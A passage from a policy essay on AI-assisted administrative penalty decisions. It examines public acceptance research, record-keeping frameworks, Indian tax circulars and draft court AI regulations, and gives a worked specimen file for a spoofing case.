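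Some tasks, such as adding up a trader's profit, have an answer that anyone can check. Others have an answer that may never be known. A trader either intended to mislead the market or did not, but usually the only record of that intention is a tribunal's finding, and a witness's honesty is often as hard to confirm. Whether a fine of a million rupees is proportionate is a different kind of question, because no hidden fact would settle it.

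Coglianese accepts a version of this limit. He thinks agencies can validate tools for specific, repeatable tasks, but cannot validate a chatbot's answer to a one-off policy question by counting how often it is right. His example of such a question is the air-quality standard for ozone, which the Environmental Protection Agency sets once for the whole country. Penalty cases are harder because they look repeatable. A regulator decides hundreds of them, so it can easily calculate a tool's success rate, but the "correct" answers are only the regulator's own earlier judgments.

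There is still a good argument for consistency where no right answer exists. If either of two fines would be defensible, it seems unfair for the amount to depend on which officer is on duty, and a program could remove that luck. A published scale of penalties could do the same, and a trader can read it and argue against it. Beatson (2018), in *AI-Supported Adjudicators*, suggests another compromise, with software that gives adjudicators relevant information but does not recommend an outcome. An officer might see what others imposed in 20 similar cases and have to explain any departure from them.

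Uniform errors are also harder to contest than varied ones. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, points out that a party can challenge an individual adjudicator for bias but cannot meaningfully inspect or contest the biases built into a model. A claimant who loses before one of many judges may be able to cite others who won on similar facts, but a single model might reject everyone in that position, leaving no contrasting decision to cite.

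Rigid software can also be consistently wrong about people who do something slightly unusual. Sales describes a British taxpayer who entered a loss in the blank space on a tax return instead of in the box where the tax authority wanted it. The authority accused him of a deliberate inaccuracy and argued that its computer read each box separately. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2021, saying in effect that a document in English keeps its meaning when a computer reads it.

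### What experiments find about acceptance

Public acceptance of algorithmic decisions concerns perceived legitimacy, which is separate from whether an authority has the right to decide that way. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) discusses the tendency to prefer human decision-makers even where algorithms generally perform better. The preference is not universal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 58 studies, which found that perceived fairness depends heavily on the field, the task and the stakes. It also describes a 2018 American experiment in which people judged humans and algorithms about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. This suggests that people would object less to an algorithm imposing a late-filing fee than to one making a finding of dishonesty.

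Involving humans can make algorithmic decisions more acceptable. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about European Union policy decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by the two together. Participants tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. They rated joint decisions as highly as those by politicians alone for the quality of the process and the results, but lower for giving citizens a say. The experiment concerned policy rather than individual penalties, and it did not test whether the politicians would have corrected the AI's mistakes.

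Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia compared human judges with AI judges in two experiments that were closer to a tribunal setting. People thought the human proceedings were fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and in some circumstances people rated the AI proceedings as no less fair. People preferred human judges more because they believed humans would be accurate and thorough than because they felt only a human could listen. They might therefore change their minds if they saw the asylum and disability figures, or good evidence that a program made fewer mistakes.

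An appeal can help too, mainly for people who lose. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people about algorithmic decisions by companies and found that an appeal process made bad outcomes seem more legitimate, while notices and impact assessments generally did not. Most of the benefit disappeared when the algorithm relied on an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or race. A trader who never learns which factors a model used could not tell whether any were arbitrary or dubious.

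People might value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, or because somebody has to listen to them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) suggests that an appeal may be worth more when a human is already involved, because complaining matters more if someone has the authority to act on it. It also predicts that applicants will value a bias audit less than an appeal, since an audit does not get their own application a second look. If the same is true of regulatory decisions, the random audits that would have exposed MiDAS may win regulators little public trust, however many errors the audits find.

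These experiments are limited because participants usually judge a short imaginary case in which they have nothing at stake. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) asked people how far they agreed that hiring or bail decisions in their country were consistent, unbiased and based on accurate information, then asked them to imagine the same decisions after an algorithm was introduced. The answers measure what people expect of an algorithm, which may differ from how they would react to losing a real case. Several of the experiments also predate the everyday use of language models, and attitudes may have changed since.

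### Why acceptance does not prove legitimacy

Robodebt was accepted in a sense, since hundreds of thousands of people paid, but their payments did not make the debts lawful. Conversely, a losing party may reject a careful order by an honest officer simply because it costs them money.

Reasons make the problem harder, since they can persuade people without informing them. Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment in 1978 in which a researcher asked people at a photocopier to let her go first with five pages. The share who agreed was 60% when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. The empty reason stopped working when she had 20 pages, so people seem to consider a request more carefully when it is more inconvenient for them.

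A trader facing a large fine will presumably read the order closely. But a language model's false explanation is much harder to recognise than Langer's empty one, because it can cover the right trades and regulation while leaving out the decisive risk score. Research on satisfaction with such an order would mostly measure how well it was written. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for administrative legitimacy, which also depends on legality, reasons, participation and review.

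Meliniotis is stricter, arguing that a fully autonomous system should never give binding judgments, however accurate it is, because a human being must take responsibility for the result. That principle seems too broad for minor decisions. In England, if a defendant in a small online claim admits a debt and asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. Few people would gain much from having a judge calculate the instalments first.

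The principle is more convincing for a contested accusation, where the accused wants someone to consider an explanation that the system's designers may not have foreseen. Even there, a named human does not guarantee fairness, since a refugee's case may go to a member who accepts only 3.3% of claims. Accepting a decision can make matters worse if it stops people from using the protections they have. A trader who receives a clear and courteous order, with a plausible but false explanation for a million-rupee fine, may think it fair and not appeal within the 45 days allowed.

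## What must the officer record so that the decision can be reviewed?

A reviewer can't tell from a persuasive order alone whether a risk score influenced it, and an ordinary case file may contain nothing about the software that selected the trader or drafted the findings. Researchers have proposed documenting either the whole system, from the moment an agency decides it wants one, or each decision.

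### Records of the whole system

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) based the approach in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* on English judicial review. A court can check who made a decision and what that person considered without knowing how the person's brain works. They argue that a court could mostly review automated decisions the same way, without understanding the model, if the agency kept records wherever a person made a choice or a machine processed data.

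They divide the life of a system into four stages. The examples in the last column are for a tool that flags market manipulation.

| Stage | Steps | What a regulator might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying the system | Legal advice, the reasons for wanting the tool, the supplier's contract |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Which past cases the model learned from, who labelled them, test results |
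| Decision-making | Deploying the tool, using it, following up | What the officer saw and did, and what then happened to the trader |
| Investigation | Auditing, disclosing | Audit findings, and what the regulator gave to courts and parties |

Earlier frameworks tended to omit the commissioning stage, but Robodebt shows why it matters. A tribunal member with one person's debt file would not have seen the government lawyers' early doubts about averaging income. The supplier's contract should also allow the agency to audit the supplier or demand information. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how software had calculated a rent subsidy, because a third party owned the system.

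At the testing stage, the agency should record which measure of success it chose and why. Critics accused an American program for predicting reoffending of racial bias because, among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white defendants. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims were true, but no developer could have satisfied both definitions of fairness. A reviewer who sees only that the program "passed its fairness test" cannot tell which definition the agency chose.

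Once the tool is in use, the records have to show what officers actually do, since practice often departs from the manual. For example, if officers are supposed to read the evidence before they open the score, only a log can show whether they do.

Cobbe and colleagues also note that decisions can be opaque because staff do not think to write things down, even when nothing is secret or complex. But they do not want agencies to record everything, because vast logs can make it hard to find the entry a reviewer needs, and they contain personal information that could leak or that the police could seek. Records should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever is likely to ask for them.

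This flexibility is also the framework's weakness. It has no fixed format, so an agency that wants to avoid scrutiny can decide that recording very little is proportionate. A trader's lawyer might also have to reconstruct a single decision from records held by several departments and a supplier.

### Ten questions about one decision

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, focuses on the step between the evidence and the official result. Organisations usually keep both but often lose the reasoning that connects them. Later readers then take the result to mean more than it did. For example, a bank might read "flagged for manipulation" as "guilty of manipulation".

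The proposal concerns unsettled claims, which nobody can resolve just by looking or by applying an agreed rule mechanically. "This trader manipulated the price" is usually such a claim. Once an officer accepts it, it becomes an official finding that other people rely on. The record of that step is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the finding, see its limits, work through the decision again, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses:

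1. What did someone assert, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision-maker consider?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Under which rule, and how did the rule apply?
6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for the status to hold?
9. Can somebody repeat the decision, and which parts can nobody repeat?
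10. Where can somebody challenge it, and on what grounds?

Brandes justifies each of the ten questions by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and asking what a reader could no longer do with it. Without the tenth answer, for instance, a trader might fully understand the order but not know where to appeal. The ninth question does not require every decision to be repeatable. An officer's view of a witness's honesty is not repeatable, and the officer can state that in the record.

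The decision-maker should write the record when issuing the decision, because a reader cannot tell an honest later account from a rationalisation. For similar reasons, Indian and American courts distrust explanations that an authority adds after a challenge. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

A record can be sufficient for review even if the decision is wrong. In one of Brandes's invented cases, a program treats a change to a clinical trial's registered aims as important because it wrongly places the change after the start of the trial. The dates in the record show that the change came before. A reader can apply the rule to those dates, find the mistake and see where to object.

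Nobody has tested whether reviewers who receive such records find more mistakes, and Brandes's case records are invented, so only argument supports the ten questions. They would also have done little about Robodebt, since officials could have answered all ten in a debt notice and still applied an unlawful rule to everyone. A regulator would do best to combine the proposals. It could document each version of its model once and cite the version number in every case file.

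### What official rules require

On 26 October 2026, India's Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs published eight circulars on the goods and services tax, partly because the government accepted that some orders were vague or ignored taxpayers' evidence, as The New Indian Express' *CBIC issues GST clarifications to curb disputes, tighten adjudication* reports. Officers must now explain why they accept or reject each submission. According to Business Standard, the line "reply has been considered" is not acceptable. The Supreme Court of India rejected much the same wording in *Travancore Rayon* 57 years earlier, which suggests that a court ruling alone does not stop officers from using such phrases.

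The board also told officers that unpaid tax or a mismatch in the figures does not by itself show fraud. The notice to the taxpayer must include specific evidence of an intention to evade tax. The Supreme Court had taken a similar position in *Tata Steel* (2026), summarised in The Legal 500's *Customs And GST Alert* (2026). These rules are a particularly useful check on automation, because mismatches are what software finds most easily.

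Mint quotes the requirement that information from AI tools "should be independently verified for accuracy before reliance or incorporation" into an order. An officer could do this without recording it, or could write "verified" without having checked anything. The file would be more useful if the officer recorded which database they searched and the date of the search.

Senior officers and appeal bodies will probably be responsible for enforcing the new standards. LiveLaw's *Tax Weekly Round-Up* (2025) reports a Calcutta High Court ruling that the board's circulars bind its officers, so a taxpayer should be able to cite a breach. But the standards apply to the goods and services tax, so they do not directly cover customs penalties like the one in the diamond case.

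The Supreme Court's draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, published in June 2026, deal more with whole systems. The Court took comments until 15 July but has apparently not yet brought the regulations into force. The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts* explains that they will bind a court only from a date that a Chief Justice sets. Each High Court's Chief Justice would set the date for the courts and tribunals under that High Court.

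The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the draft's scope clause, which includes tribunals and "statutory Commissions performing adjudicatory functions". The draft would therefore cover the Securities Appellate Tribunal. It is less clear whether it would cover SEBI's adjudicating officers, because SEBI is a board that also investigates and makes rules. Business Standard's *SC releases draft rules for use of AI in courts* says the draft covers "statutory adjudicatory bodies", which might include them.

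Courts would have to keep registers of their AI systems and databases of incidents, audit the systems every year, and tell the parties when AI had materially assisted with a case. Officers would normally have to verify AI output, although according to Mondaq's *Human Primacy In The Age Of Algorithms*, they could skip this step if they recorded their reasons. That exception weakens the protection, but a reviewer could still use those records to find the unverified orders and examine them first.

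The draft bans risk scoring completely. DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026*, a summary by an Indian data-security body, defines this as using AI to estimate future conduct, such as reoffending or failing to appear in court. A score for alleged past manipulation therefore seems to fall outside the ban. The draft also bans opaque systems, which Business Standard describes as covering matters that affect "rights or personal liberty", while The Indian Express mentions only personal liberty. Because a fine does not restrict personal liberty, the exact wording could decide whether a regulator may use an opaque model in a penalty case.

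Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it and to publish the result. The directive sorts systems into four impact levels and imposes heavier duties at the higher levels.

Australian and American federal law also have older duties to give reasons, which apply whether or not an officer used software. An Australian officer could probably comply by stating the findings and the evidence for them, without mentioning a score used only to select the case. Brandes notes that in the United States, a court that finds an explanation too thin to review should obtain a fuller one from the agency.

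| Rule | Status | What it adds to the file | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian tax circulars, 2026 | In force | An answer to each submission, and evidence of intent before a fraud charge | Senior officers and appeal bodies |
| Indian court regulations, 2026 | Draft | AI registers, incident records, audits, and reasons for skipping verification | AI committees, under a central body at the Supreme Court |
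| Canada's directive, 2019 | In force | A published impact assessment | The Treasury Board |
| Australian law on written reasons | In force | Findings of fact and the evidence for them | Courts |
| American law on the agency record | In force | The grounds that the agency relied on at the time | Courts |

### A specimen file

Suppose a regulator with powers like SEBI's fines a trader for spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to make demand look stronger than it is. Over five days in May 2026, this invented trader placed large orders to buy one company's shares, sold shares of her own while those orders were open, and then cancelled the orders. A surveillance model flagged her account. The last column of her file shows which ground of appeal or review each entry would help to test.

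| Item | Entry in the file | Ground it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Model version 3.2 flagged the account on 18 May. A named investigator looked at the trades and opened the case the next day. | Improper reason for starting the case |
| Inputs | 42 cancelled orders, their size, how long each stayed open, and the account's sales. | Irrelevant matter used |
| Score | 0.81. The model flags accounts at 0.70. | Finding without evidence, if the officer treats the score as proof |
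| Known error rate | In 2025 investigators confirmed manipulation in 72 of 400 flagged accounts (18%). Nobody has measured the rate for scores above 0.80. | Finding without evidence |
| Independent check | The stock exchange's log shows that the trader cancelled 38 orders and the exchange cancelled four at the close. In 31 cases she cancelled within two seconds of selling. | Finding without evidence |
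| Answer to the score | The trader said that four of the cancellations were not hers. The officer agreed and had the model run again, which gave 0.76. | Argument unanswered |
| Answer to the allegation | She said that a risk-control program cancelled her orders whenever the price rose by 0.5%. The officer accepted this for seven orders and rejected it for 31. | Argument unanswered |
| Use of a language model | It summarised her 22-page reply and left out the risk-control program. The officer had read the full reply and signed a provisional view on 6 August, a day before opening the summary. | Relevant matter ignored, or a decision that was not the officer's own |
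| Legal rule | Nobody may mislead other investors by placing orders that they do not intend to carry out. | Wrong legal test |
| Penalty | 600,000 rupees. She gained about 186,000 rupees, repeated the conduct over five days and had no earlier breach. The loss to other investors is unknown. | Disproportionate penalty |
| Limits and appeal | The finding covers 31 orders in one company's shares. She has 45 days to appeal to the tribunal. | Unfair procedure, if the notice of appeal rights is wrong |

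The central paragraph of the order could then read:

> The exchange's log shows that on 31 occasions between 11 and 15 May the trader placed a large buy order, sold 2,000 shares while it was open, and cancelled it within two seconds of the sale. She says that a risk-control program cancelled her orders whenever the price rose by 0.5%. Her settings confirm this, and the program explains seven other cancellations, which this decision does not rely on. It does not explain these 31, because the price had risen by less than 0.5% each time. She offers no other explanation. The repeated sequence shows that she placed the orders to help her own sales and did not intend to buy.

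A reviewer can test whether these reasons depend on the model by deleting every reference to it from the file. The paragraph giving the reasons would not change. If the order had said that her trading "was characteristic of manipulation", the reviewer would have to ask whether an officer or a model had decided what was characteristic.

The officer also checked the 42 suspicious cancellations the model had counted and removed 11 of them. A tribunal that sees those corrections has some evidence that a person worked through the material. It can also disagree with the officer on a specific point, for example, by finding that the exchange's clock was not accurate enough to show whether the sale or the cancellation came first.

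The score belongs in the file even though the order does not need it. Auditors need it to measure the model's error rate, and a court may want to know whether the officer saw it before reading the evidence. The trader could correct the four wrong cancellations only because the regulator had shown her the model's inputs, which the law may or may not have required it to do.

The first entry would rarely help on appeal, but it would be useful in an audit of whom the model selects.

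### The cost, and the risk of box-ticking

Suppose a file like this takes an officer two extra hours. For the 640 people and firms in SEBI's 2025–26 adjudications, that would come to at most 1,280 hours, less than one officer's working year. That is little work compared with an appeal and a remand. But two hours for each of the roughly 433,000 people in Robodebt would have come to about 866,000 hours, or about 540 working years. An agency deciding cases on that scale cannot write a file like the trader's for each one. It would have to rely on good records of the system, short individual records, and fuller files for a random sample and for anyone who objects.

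Recording a version number, such as "version 3.2", does not help a reviewer if the supplier has since overwritten that version, so the regulator has to keep a working copy of it. If the regulator rents a language model from another company, it may be unable to keep a copy, and should then save the request and the answer. These files contain trading records and personal details, so the regulator has to protect them and log who opens them.

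Perfunctory approval was a problem long before AI. An Indian tax official had to approve draft assessments in cases that began with a search, and approved 246 of them with a single letter. According to TaxGuru, the Delhi High Court held in October 2025 that each approval had to be specific to its case and show that the official had consciously considered that case. The single letter made the lack of review easy to detect. If software had produced 246 letters, each with the right name and a sentence about the facts, the court would have had much more trouble seeing that nobody had read the drafts.

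Brandes found the same weakness in automatic checks. A program that tested only whether a record had the right structure accepted one in which the claim, the rule, its scope and the route of challenge were all blank. Stricter checks rejected that record, but they accepted sample records that Brandes had distributed as models of the format. Those samples used identical wording on how to challenge a decision, although the decisions came from five unrelated fields.

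Real records had similar defects. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that restrict a user's content have to give a statement of reasons and send a version of it to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, with a language model doing the first grading. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", the French word for "empty", in the compulsory box for the facts. Another admitted that it had copied the date of the decision into the box for the date of the content because it could not upload the statement otherwise.

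Twenty-five statements are a very small sample, and content moderation happens much faster than a penalty case. Even so, a regulator that made the specimen file a compulsory form should expect some officers to enter whatever the software accepts. The regulator could search for wording that recurs across many files, which a person reading one file at a time would miss. It could also leave out questions that do not apply, since an officer who repeatedly has to write "not applicable" may stop reading the questions.

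Officers may leave their use of AI out of the record if they can be punished for it. Tax officials in the Indian state of Telangana had been using AI unofficially to draft notices and orders and to summarise case records. In August 2026 their department banned them from putting taxpayers' data into outside AI tools and warned of disciplinary action and prosecution. The New Indian Express' *Lack of clarity on AI usage causes confusion* reports that the department provided neither an approved tool nor a budget for one. The ban protects taxpayers' privacy, but it also gives an overworked officer who breaks it a strong reason not to record having done so. An authority that wants to know how its officers use AI has to give them a lawful way to use it.

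### What no file can prove

An officer can also lie in the record. Brandes took a truthful record of how reviewers had labelled an item of data and rewrote the dissenting opinions as agreement. The false version read well and passed every automatic check. Only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker had not written could expose it. In the spoofing case, the exchange's log can be used for this comparison because the regulator's officer cannot alter it.

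Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Shreya Chappidi and colleagues. Most respondents who thought record-keeping had changed their organisation considered the change positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A system that keeps every earlier version would reveal those edits, but it could not show that the first version was true.

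There is no outside log of what the officer thought. The provisional view of 6 August shows that the officer reached a conclusion before opening the language model's summary, but the officer might already have known about the score of 0.81 for weeks. Perhaps the score made the trader's explanation seem less plausible, and an officer who had never seen it would have given her the benefit of the doubt on more than seven orders. The officer, like the Forest Service board in *Kraipak*, may not know what influenced the decision.

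A regulator can, however, measure the influence of scores across many cases. Suppose it removes the score from 100 of 200 files, chosen at random, before officers decide them. If officers penalise 70 of the 100 traders whose files include a score, and only 55 of the other 100, the scores are probably leading to extra penalties. The regulator could then decide whether officers should see scores at all. It still could not tell which of the 70 traders would have escaped a penalty without the score, because all 70 files might contain complete and sensible reasons.
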